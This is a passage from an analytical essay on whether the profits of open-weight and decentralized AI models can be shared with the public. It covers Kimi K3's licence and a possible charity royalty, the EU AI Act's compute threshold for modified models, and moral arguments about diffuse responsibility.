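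Companies that host a model can pass duties of this kind on to their customers. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers from using the models or their output to build competing AI, and from removing Moonshot's notices. A host could pass on a payment clause in the same way, and would probably pass on the cost too. If K3 hosts sold $1 billion of access in a year, the charity would receive $50 million.

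One practical obstacle is counting the tokens. Reuters reported that auditing was among the unresolved issues in the cloud talks. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* notes that the company paying would also be counting the tokens. A charity would have less leverage over Amazon than Moonshot has, since Moonshot can at least refuse to license its next model.

Self-hosting is even harder to monitor. Under K3's licence, internal use is free, so a bank that replaces a department with K3 owes nothing. A developer could remove that exemption, but it wouldn't know whom to bill. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that developers cannot observe or trace how people use a model once the weights are public. They were writing about misuse, but a developer trying to collect a royalty would have the same problem.

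Hosts and deployers could also avoid the clause by choosing a different model. K2.5 will remain available without a royalty because its weights are already public on those terms, but a newer free model from another developer would be a better substitute. Hosts may have fewer free alternatives in future, since Alibaba, which also publishes models, has been seeking revenue-sharing deals, according to Reuters. But if only Kimi carried a 5% charge for charity, hosts would have a reason to promote its competitors.

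A royalty would also disqualify the model as open source. Under the usual definition, maintained by the nonprofit Open Source Initiative, a licence can't require a royalty when someone sells the software as part of a larger package, or restrict its use in business. The Initiative's separate definition for AI requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. A clause that makes large hosts pay, or even negotiate, doesn't meet these definitions. Developers can still legally use such a clause, and Willison credits Moonshot with calling K3 "open weight" rather than open source. But some users accept only licences that meet the definition, so the developer would lose them.

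The law on model weights is less clear than the law on software. A licence permits something that would otherwise infringe a right, which for ordinary programs is the copyright in code that people wrote. Weights are numbers that a training process calculates automatically, and American copyright protects only works with a human author, so it is unsettled whether weights qualify. If they don't, the developer would have to rely on contract law and show that the company it is suing had agreed to the terms. That is easy to show if the company is a host that signed a deal, but much harder if it got its copy from someone else. Trade secret law can't help, because the developer published the weights.

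Kimi also faces the risk of sanctions. US officials have accused Moonshot of copying from an Anthropic model and illegally acquiring Nvidia chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the company might go on a trade blacklist. Moonshot denies copying. Interconnected argues that Moonshot's new licence makes American restrictions easier to apply. Courts might treat a free download as a transfer of information, which the government may have no power to block, but a revenue-sharing contract is plainly a business deal. If the United States blacklisted Moonshot, American hosts could not lawfully sign such a contract, and any public share that depended on it would be lost.

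### Free release as a form of sharing

Moonshot may have already shared enough by paying to train a model that rivals those of much richer companies and then letting anyone download it. Tse and colleagues list benefit-sharing among the advantages of open weights, because communities in developing regions can study and adapt frontier models that they could never have trained. Smaller businesses can also enter markets that a few large companies might otherwise control. Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind the framework, develops open models itself.

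Nagle and Yue's figures give this argument some support. If open models could save customers $24.8 billion in a year, their benefits could exceed the annual payments from most pledges. No board has to choose who receives these benefits, and the developer can't revoke them.

But a company may publish a model as an investment rather than a gift. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates, using data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that the short-term benefits developers get from openness cover less than half of their costs at the time. Developers therefore seem to be counting on later returns, such as a larger following for their next model. Moonshot's valuation rose about eightfold in the months around the K3 release. Publishing a model can still benefit others, but a company that expects to profit from it has a weaker claim to have paid its share.

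It is also unclear how much credit Moonshot deserves for giving Kimi away. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* argues that if open developers train on the output of closed models, they are largely using work the closed companies paid for. Artzi also suspects that the Chinese state supports some of these developers, though it is hard to know how much. If either is true of Moonshot, part of the credit belongs to other companies or to Chinese taxpayers.

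Even if releasing Kimi for free settles what Moonshot owes, it doesn't settle whether Nvidia, Cursor or a bank that runs Kimi for itself owes anything. They got the model for free and may have made more money from it than Moonshot did. Someone who thinks AI profits carry a duty to share has no obvious reason to exempt profits from a free model.

The weights themselves are also of limited use to most people. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a standard data-center chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 20 of them just to hold the model. Analysts quoted by Reuters expect few customers to run K3 themselves for this reason. Smaller models are easier to run, and one enthusiast got Kimi K2.5 working on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, but at about 1.7 tokens a second, it would need roughly seven minutes to write a page. Most people will get Kimi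 from a host at the market price, so the benefit they receive in practice is a discount.

The largest gains go to those who have something the model makes more valuable, such as customers, private data, brands or data centers. Economists call these complementary assets. Suppose an insurer with ten million customers and a two-person start-up with none both download K3.1 Pro. If the model saves a dollar per customer each year, the insurer gains $10 million a year and the start-up gains nothing. Because everyone has the same model, it gives neither company an advantage over the other, and the profit goes to the one with assets the other cannot copy.

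The same reasoning has harsh implications for people who live by their skills. A translator can download Kimi, but so can every client and competitor. At $6 a document, down from $80, the translator would have to translate more than thirteen times as many documents to bring in the same revenue, and there may not be enough demand for that.

### What the signers of the open-weights letter stand to gain

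On July 24, 2026, a week after K3 went on sale, 25 companies and organizations signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter argues that open weights create competition, which "keeps the gains of AI broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". It recommends more computing for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared training resources, and no premature restrictions on open models. It doesn't propose that anyone who profits from open models should pay a share.

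Most of the signers would benefit if policymakers agreed. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase chip sales, and Dell sells the servers that hold the chips. Microsoft rents out computing and already offers K3 on its platform through Fireworks, as *FW-Kimi-K3*. Software companies such as Box, Replit and ServiceNow buy AI to put in their own products, so cheaper models reduce their costs. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would otherwise pay closed developers. Meta and Mistral have published models of their own.

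The letter's opponents have interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, even though they mostly sell closed models, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that nobody can recall or update a dangerous model after its release. Anthropic also has a financial interest, since Axios notes that margins at both Anthropic and OpenAI could shrink if free models turned AI into a commodity.

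The letter could still be right about competition, which did lower the price of K2.5. But AI can get cheaper while a few of the businesses around it take most of the profit. Nvidia already keeps more than half of its revenue as profit. A market with dozens of competing models and one dominant chip maker would fit the letter's recommendations, and most of the profit could still go to the chip maker.

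### If the best models stay closed

A defender of pledges could accept all of this and still argue that open models don't matter much, because the most valuable work will always go to the best models. As long as those are closed, they have owners who can be found and asked to share. How strong this reply is depends on how far ahead the closed models are and how much of the money they earn because of that lead.

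Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. On its index, which combines the results of many tests, the average difference was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Tests with public questions may overstate open models' abilities, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with private data.

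A four-month lead gives a developer little time to build a fortune. For example, a closed developer might build the first model that can handle a certain kind of legal review, and law firms might pay it $10 million a month. If an open model caught up after four months and hosts drove the price down to cost, the developer would have earned $40 million in revenue at the higher price. A ten-month lead would have earned it $100 million, and a five-year lead $600 million. Once the open model arrives, the law firms and their clients, who have made no pledge to share their gains, keep the savings.

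In practice, customers don't all switch as soon as an open model catches up. Nagle and Yue found that most still pay for closed models that cost far more, which helps the defender. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A developer that loses its legal review business after four months may by then be selling something better.

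In Interconnects, Lambert predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each be worth between $2 trillion and $10 trillion in five to ten years, as part of an oligopoly like today's cloud market. Lambert also expects the businesses around open models to capture far more value overall, with the revenue and margins spread across many firms. If Lambert is right, the identifiable owners at the frontier will have plenty to pledge, but pledges from all of them would still leave out most of the profit from AI.

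## The European rule on who answers for a modified model

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties along a chain of model developers, whether or not they have promised anything. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. They count as a provider wherever they are based and even if they give the model away. The duties concern documentation and safety, and none requires a provider to share money. But the European Commission, which enforces them, has had to decide who answers for a model that several companies have changed, and a law on sharing AI wealth would have to do the same.

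The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sort models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce its dangers, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack.

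Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who changes a model becomes the provider of the new version. According to the European Commission, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modifier becomes a provider if training the modified version uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

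Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. A modifier that retrains all the parameters therefore exceeds the threshold when it uses more than about a third as much data as the original developer. The Commission reasons that by then the model has probably changed enough for regulators and customers to need new information about it.

A modifier that doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original developer used must use a fixed limit of 3.3×10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk or 3.3×10²² for any other, a third of the corresponding thresholds above. Since most original models will have used more compute than the threshold for their class, a modifier using the fixed limit usually faces a stricter test than one that knows the real figure.

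A new provider normally answers only for its own changes. It has to document them, summarize the data it added and apply a copyright policy to that data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes the modified version does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties.

Below the threshold, the original provider seems to remain responsible, even for changes somebody else made. The law firm Orrick reads the guidelines this way in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), with an exception for a modified model sold under the modifier's own name or trademark. The examples below ignore that exception. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

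The main amendments of 2026 left the rule in place. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI and banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change for modifiers. The official text of the European Commission's *Article 51* still has the 10²⁵ figure. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure because tens of models were about to pass it. Raising it to 10²⁶ would make the fallback threshold for systemic-risk models ten times higher but would not change the one-third test.

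### An example with four modifiers

If a developer trains a model with 3×10²⁵ operations and publishes both the weights and that figure, the threshold for modifiers is 10²⁵ operations.

| Modification | Operations | Share of the original | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tune | 10²¹ | 0.003% | No |
| Large specialist fine-tune | 10²⁴ | 3% | No |
| Partial retraining | 5×10²⁴ | 17% | No, but yes if the original figure were unknown |
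| Heavy retraining | 1.2×10²⁵ | 40% | Yes, with the systemic-risk duties |

The ordinary fine-tune uses one ten-thousandth of the computation needed to reach the threshold. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, that fine-tune costs about $2,000, and reaching the threshold costs about $21 million.

The European Commission says few modifications may meet the test now, but it expects more to as modifiers use more compute. Cursor's Composer 2 may already meet it. If the Kimi base accounted for only a quarter of Composer 2's compute, as a Cursor employee said, then Cursor used three times as much compute as went into the base, or nine times the amount needed to meet the test.

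### Open release and charging money

If an open model doesn't pose systemic risk, its provider doesn't have to write documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and a provider outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The developer in the example doesn't qualify for these exemptions because its model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

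To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and pass on the model for free. The European Commission rules out licences that charge for commercial use or add conditions once a product has a certain number of users. Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify because it requires larger hosts to agree terms with Moonshot. A developer can still sell optional support or a premium version, as long as nobody has to buy anything to use the free model.

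A licence that made hosts pay a charity would probably not qualify for the exemption for open releases either, so the developer would have to write the documentation that an ordinary open release avoids. This is little work for a large company, but it means European law treats developers better if they let hosts keep all their revenue than if they reserve part of it for the public.

### How a developer might respond to an openness rule

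Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, use a game with two players to study exemptions of this kind. A "generalist" has built a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" may fine-tune it for a particular field. The regulator sets a threshold θ between 0 and 1 for how open a model must be, and a penalty p, the cost of complying with the duties that apply to models below the threshold. The threshold measures openness, so it is a different kind of line from the Commission's one-third test. The players then move in three steps:

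1. They bargain over δ, the share of revenue the generalist would get from a fully closed model.
2. The generalist chooses an openness level ω, from 0 for a model it doesn't release to 1 for a fully open one.
3. The specialist decides how far to raise the model's performance, from α₀ to α₁.

Total revenue equals the final performance, α₁. The generalist receives a fraction δ(1 − ω) of it, which falls to zero when the model is fully open. It also gains reputation worth εωα₁. The specialist gets the rest of the revenue, and its best choice is to improve the model by

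α₁ − α₀ = ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω] / 2,

where c is the cost of running the model per unit of performance. With an even bargain (δ = 0.5) and c = 0.1, the specialist improves performance by about 0.03 if openness is 0.1, by 0.175 if it is 0.5 and by 0.45 if the model is fully open. So openness leads to a better product and also moves revenue from the generalist to the specialist.

Without regulation, a generalist with a strong model tends to keep it closed, because it can sell the model without anyone's help. A generalist with a weak one may open it partway so that the specialist can make it worth buying. With regulation, the generalist will open its model to the threshold only if the penalty is greater than

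θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁].

The expression adds the cost of releasing the model to the revenue the generalist gives up, then subtracts the reputation the generalist gains and the running costs it no longer pays. A stricter threshold or a stronger base model therefore requires a larger penalty.

Qiu and colleagues find three possible outcomes. If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both players worse off without making the model more open. In extreme cases, the generalist withdraws the model. If the base model is weak, some combinations of threshold and penalty make both players better off, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. If the base model is strong, a stricter threshold can help the specialist only by making the generalist worse off. Qiu and colleagues suggest adjusting penalties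 to features of the model, such as its performance.

The game leaves out customers and competing developers. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work by Xu and colleagues in which partial openness leaves developers, fine-tuners and consumers all worse off than no openness would. Even a successful openness rule would make a share of AI wealth harder to collect, because it would move revenue from one generalist to possibly thousands of specialists.

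### If the rule assigned a share of the profits

If the EU required every provider to give away 10% of the profit from its model, a company that spends $2,000 on an ordinary fine-tune and earns $50 million a year from the result would owe nothing, because it is not a provider. A research lab that spends $25 million on a heavy retraining and gives away the result would be a provider but would have no profit to share. Hosts and banks that run the model unchanged would also owe nothing, because they do no training and so are not providers.

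Compute is a better test of who should document a modified model than of who owes a share of the wealth it produces. A company that retrains a model on a great deal of new data knows things about it that nobody else does, so it should write them down. But the company that did the most training may not have made the most money.

If the original provider stayed responsible for every modification below the threshold, as Orrick suggests it does now, it would owe a share of profits it never received. Dividing the duty in proportion to compute would hardly help, because on $1 million of profit from an ordinary fine-tune, the fine-tuner would be responsible for $33 and the original provider for the remaining $999,967.

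Several companies can together change a model extensively without any of them becoming a provider. Suppose ten companies in turn retrain the model from the example, each using 9×10²⁴ operations, or 30% of the original figure. Together they use three times as much compute as the first developer did, but none of them exceeds the one-third threshold. The European Commission compares each modification with "the original model" and gives modifiers no rule for adding up successive modifications. If "original" means the version each company received, the threshold rises with each modification. Ten companies that each added just under a third of the total so far could raise the total compute to almost 18 times the starting figure. The first developer would still be the only provider, despite having done less than 6% of the training.

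The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that such a chain had changed the model significantly, but it would still have to choose whom to hold responsible. If it added up the compute along the chain, the second company would pass the threshold and the first would not, although both had done the same amount of work. That may be acceptable when the duty is to update a document, but it would be hard to defend if the second company had to give up a tenth of its profit while the first kept everything.

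Lowering the threshold would cover more of the chain, but also many people who make no money. At 10²¹ operations, a hobbyist who rented eight H100s for four days could become a provider. The Act already excuses people who develop models for non-professional or scientific purposes and allows simpler compliance for small companies, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 109* sets out. A sharing law could copy those exceptions or apply only above a certain profit. But a profit threshold would exempt the hobbyist by itself, so keeping the compute test as well would mainly exempt profitable companies.

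Those companies would also have a reason to report low figures. The guidelines accept a provider's best estimate of its compute if it is within 30% of the true figure. The heavy retraining in the example used 1.2×10²⁵ operations, so an honest estimate of 9.5×10²⁴ would be within the margin and below the threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute. The EU would need that capacity more if a low estimate could save a company millions.

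The Act also has a test based on how people use AI. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company may become the provider of a modified system if its changes make the system high-risk. Recruitment tools can count as high-risk, for example, and the duties for such uses will apply from December 2027. A sharing duty based on use could apply to a company that makes large profits from a cheap fine-tune, or to a bank that does no training. But someone would still have to work out how much of the bank's profit came from the model.

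## Decentralized training and models with no single maker

The EU's rule for modified models assumes that somebody developed the original. With decentralized training, the original can be the work of dozens of parties who may never have met. Several groups have trained models this way since 2024. Some pay the computers' owners in crypto tokens, which are tradable digital assets unrelated to the text tokens a model reads.

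### How 30 contributors trained INTELLECT-1

In October 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect began training INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day run on a trillion tokens of text and code. Thirty companies and individuals provided computers in five countries on three continents. The run started with four nodes, each a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and used up to 14 at once.

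In a data center, chips normally exchange updates after every training step. The connections between INTELLECT-1's nodes were about a thousand times slower, so each node kept a full copy of the model and trained it alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, on its own part of the data. Then the nodes compared results. If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θᵢ is node i's copy at the end, k nodes calculate the average difference

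Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ)

and use it to update θ. Everyone then starts the next round from the same new model.

Suppose one parameter starts at 5.0 and three nodes finish with 4.6, 5.2 and 4.9. The average change is −0.1, so simple averaging gives a new value of 4.9. INTELLECT-1's update also took earlier rounds into account. The second node raised the parameter while the other two lowered it, and its work is now mixed with theirs. After about 900 rounds, nobody can tell which contributor made which part of the model.

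Prime Intellect was in charge of INTELLECT-1 throughout. When four of twelve nodes dropped out at once, its team resumed training from a saved copy. Prime Intellect then fine-tuned the model with the company Arcee AI and published the weights, data and code. INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 13B, a slightly larger model trained on twice as much text, scored 54.8%.

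The contributors were sponsors, so they had no income from the model to share. Some would also be hard to find, because Jaghouar and colleagues thank not just Hugging Face and the research firm SemiAnalysis but also contributors listed as "@oldmankotaro", "kiteman" and "washout_segment_0b".

### The runs of 2025 and 2026

Nous Research, another start-up, followed with Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company called the model's training the largest distributed pretraining run ever and said it would now train several new models in parallel and aim for quality.

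Prime Intellect and Nous approved each participant, while Covenant AI let anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants helped train Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter model. They earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in a crypto token called TAO and is divided into "subnets", each with its own task.

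Paying strangers requires a way to check their work. In each round, software called a validator tested a sample of the submitted updates by measuring how much each one improved the model's text predictions. If an update helped more on random data than on the participant's assigned data, the participant got a negative score, because the work was probably copied. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and the validator accepted 16.9.

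Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, just above Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. In *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark (2026) judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026. Clark cofounded Anthropic, which makes competing models, but the test scores fit his assessment.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis Research divided the work differently, by cutting an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven consecutive slices. Each contributor's computer held only one slice, and text passed through all seven in turn. People could therefore join with consumer graphics chips that could not have held the whole model during training. Over 40 days, 330 nodes took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100 chips in one place.

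A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at six times the parameters times the tokens, which gives these rough sizes:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who supplied the computers | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10²² | 30 sponsors | Prime Intellect |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3×10²³ | Approved participants | Nous Research |
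| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5×10²³ | At least 70 participants, paid in TAO | Covenant AI |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3×10²² | 330 nodes, plus Pluralis's own | Pluralis Research |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7×10²⁰ | 48 rented chips | Macrocosmos |

Orion-100B has the most parameters of the five models but by far the least training. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that it is the largest run of its kind to the team's knowledge, but Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days because of the cost. The run tested the system on chips in five American data centers, and letting outsiders join is still a future step. 0G makes a rival claim in *DiLoCoX*, that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model nine months before Covenant-72B became famous. Covenant-72B used the most training operations of any model in the table.

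All of these are small next to the leading models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the computing behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B finished after that analysis but falls within the same range. The computing used in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against five-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

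Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough computers to catch up this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have trained a model with about 2×10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is roughly 40 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, and similar to that of GPT-4's generation. A network with as much money invested in it as Bitcoin could reach 3×10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier model in 2025. Volunteers alone would therefore probably not be enough, and a decentralized model near the frontier would have to pay its contributors, in which case there would be income to share.

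A model can also be open without being decentralized. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model whose code, experiments and training logs are public. Training it on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about five times as many operations as training Covenant-72B. But a single project runs the training, on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori.

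### Somebody is usually in charge

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use "decentralised" only for training with no central coordinator. A network falls short of their definition if its computers synchronize through a single server, or if an organization assigns the work and manages the machines. They found that no training system was fully decentralized as of mid-2025.

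Avraham and colleagues write that Pluralis's 2026 run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". A single program, the Authorizer, decided who could join and which slice of the model they would work on. Only Pluralis's machines averaged the contributors' weights, because an unreliable contributor could have spoiled a round. Those machines also saved regular copies of the slices, so Pluralis could presumably have put the whole model together, although no contributor held all of it.

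Who controls Bittensor is disputed. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, and its founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor cofounder Jacob Steeves still controlled the network. Three people had to approve upgrades together, but Dare called this "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare also accused Steeves of cutting off the new crypto tokens that Covenant's subnets earned. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reported the next day that Steeves denied having the power to do that.

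Covenant-72B had an identifiable developer, whoever is right about Bittensor as a whole. Covenant AI designed the training, set the rules for joining and released the model under its own name. The training run also passed the EU's 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, so a regulator looking for the provider would probably start with Covenant AI.

Steeves predicted that Covenant's departure would lead to the first subnets that "run headless". He personally rebuilt Covenant's old subnet four days later and renamed it Teutonic, according to *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer* by TAO Daily, a site friendly to Bittensor. Dendrite Holdings has since published a 10-billion-parameter model from the new subnet's open competition under its own name, in *Teutonic-I 10B*. So far, then, the subnet and its model can still be traced to an identifiable person and a company.

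### Who could owe a share

The coordinator is the easiest party to bind to a pledge, because the start-ups in this field have founders and shareholders who could pledge equity, as Anthropic's founders did. Kryś and colleagues estimated that these start-ups had raised about $145 million in venture capital, including $50 million for Nous and $20 million for Prime Intellect. As with Kimi, an equity pledge would not cover what other people earn from the free models, and Covenant-72B's permissive licence gives Covenant AI no claim on that money.

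Covenant AI did make a measurable gain. After announcing its exit, it sold 37,000 TAO, a crypto token, for about $10.2 million, according to *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*. A pledge of 80% would have yielded about $8.2 million. The computing for Covenant-72B would cost roughly $1 million at the chip speed and rental price in the EU example, but Covenant also had staff to pay, and the tokens it sold may not all have come from this model. The $10.2 million came from people who wanted to own TAO, not from customers of the model. If TAO later became worthless, Covenant would have been sharing money that those buyers lost.

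The owners of the computers are in a weaker position to pay. Cruz estimates that the eight chips a Covenant participant needed cost about $50 an hour, or $36,000 for 30 days. A participant who earned $40,000 in TAO over those 30 days would make a profit of $4,000. But TAO fell 15% within two hours of Covenant's announcement. After a fall like that, the same TAO would be worth $34,000, and the participant would have lost $2,000. A share of revenue would take money even from participants who had made a loss, and the amount owed under a share of profit would depend on the day they sold their TAO.

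How a network divides its rewards also affects whether any contributor is worth pursuing for a share. On Teutonic, the best model takes all the subnet's rewards until a better one beats it. Macrocosmos's system pays contributors in proportion to their work, according to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025). If a subnet paid out $1 million a month, Teutonic's rule could give all of it to one developer, who would be worth pursuing. A proportional rule might give $1,000 each to a thousand people, who would spend most of it on chips and electricity.

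People who hold TAO could gain without training anything. Their gain can be measured from TAO's market price, but that price reflects every subnet on the network, so nobody could say how much of the gain Covenant-72B caused. Many holders are also known only by a digital wallet address. Tax authorities can ask exchanges who their customers are, but a charity trying to collect on a moral duty can't.

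The users of a model with no single maker may gain the most from it, and they are no easier to find than the users of any other open-weight model. A bank that runs the model on its own server gets the same use from it whether one company or 70 strangers trained it.

### What would change without a coordinator

A network that truly ran itself would have nobody to sign a pledge. Its founders could write the share into the software before training began, so that 5% of every reward went to a charity's account. This could be stronger than a revocable promise, because the charity would get its share before any contributor was paid, and nobody would need to go to court to collect it.

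Using the network's software to send 5% to a charity would work only as long as the software stayed the same. If a few people could approve upgrades, they could remove the 5%, and the network would have a coordinator. If nobody could change the software, the money would keep going to the same account even if the charity closed or its managers stole from it. Contributors could also copy the software, delete the charity's share and start a rival network that paid about 5% more.

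At Pluralis, Avraham and colleagues are working on a way to train models whose full weights no participant can ever extract, which could make copying harder. People could use such a model only through the network, and a rival that copied the software would still have to train its own model. The network could charge for access, so the contributors would collectively own something that earned money, which they don't when the weights are free to download. The fees would also give a built-in public share a steady source of income.

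Without such a rule, a collector would have to pursue contributors one at a time. If 10,000 people each made $500 from a run, 10% of their gains would be $500,000, or $50 per person. If finding and billing each person cost $60, the collector would lose $100,000.

### When nobody trained the whole system

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B each ended as a single set of weights that somebody could publish. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be more diffuse, first appearing in a network of agents. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, and an agent is an AI system that can use tools and carry out tasks by itself. No single agent would be generally capable, but together they could be, because they have different skills and can pass work to one another. The paper calls this "patchwork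 AGI".

Suppose a manufacturer would pay up to $1,000 for a study of a foreign market. It runs an agent, built on a free model, on its own computers. That agent hires three others to find data, analyze it and write it up. Each of the three belongs to a different company and charges $100. None of the four agents could have produced the study alone, and nobody trained them to work as a team. The three companies earn $300 in total, and the manufacturer gets the other $700 of value, minus the cost of running its agent. Even if all three companies had pledged everything they earned, the pledges would not cover most of the benefit.

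Payments in such a network might still be easier to trace than contributions to a shared model, because each job has a buyer, a seller and a price. As a safety measure, Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in controlled markets with reputations and records that others can audit. The same records would show who earned what. If one company ran the market and charged a commission, it would also be an obvious party to ask for a share.

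The hypothesis is still a conjecture, and the most capable models so far have come from single companies. A large team of agents doesn't fit the hypothesis if they are all copies of one company's model, because that company trained them all and its revenue grows as the team grows.

### Moral duties that nobody promised

A person who has signed nothing might still have a moral duty to share. Two examples help test the arguments for this. One is a contributor who rented chips, helped train a model like Covenant-72B and sold the TAO at a profit. The other is the owner of a translation agency who downloaded the finished model and then dismissed a translator.

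The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson held each official responsible to the extent that their own acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He didn't want to put all the blame on the person at the top or on the organization as a whole.

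The contributor passes this test, having chosen to join and known what the computing was for. Thompson doesn't accept that people escape responsibility just because somebody else would have done the same. A contributor could claim to have made no difference, because Covenant AI deliberately kept slightly more participants active than it needed, so anyone who left was quickly replaced. But if that excuse worked for one contributor, it would work for all 70, which would imply that nobody had helped to make the model.

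It is harder to show that the contributor is responsible for anything that calls for payment. Thompson was writing mainly about officials who share in a wrong, and training a language model is not usually a wrong. The agency's owner, who decided to dismiss the translator, is much closer to the loss. Yet a baker who opens a better shop does not normally owe compensation to the baker next door. The owner's responsibility creates a debt only if we also accept that people who gain from a new technology should compensate those it harms. If that is right, Thompson's test makes the owner a better candidate to pay than the contributor.

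Virginia Held defended a different kind of duty in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). In one example, strangers on a subway car watch one passenger attack another, and could easily stop the attack by acting together. Held argued that the strangers can be responsible as a group for doing nothing, because any reasonable person could see what was needed. In another example, a man is trapped under a collapsed building and passers-by can't agree how to free him. It isn't obvious what they should do, but they can still be responsible for failing to organize themselves to decide.

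Contributors to a training run are better organized than subway passengers, since they already follow common rules and software divides the rewards among them. But it isn't obvious how much they should give away or to whom, so their case is more like that of the collapsed building. Held's argument would at most require them to set up a way of deciding, such as a vote before the run on whether to set aside part of the rewards. A contributor who proposed the vote and lost would have met much of that requirement.

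The agency's owner belongs to a far less organized group, which includes everyone who uses the model. The group has no membership list, and some of its members are competitors. An owner who gave money might lose business to an agency that didn't. Users could organize through a trade association or by supporting a law that applied to all of them. Held's argument gives them a reason to do so, but it doesn't determine how much the owner should pay in the meantime.

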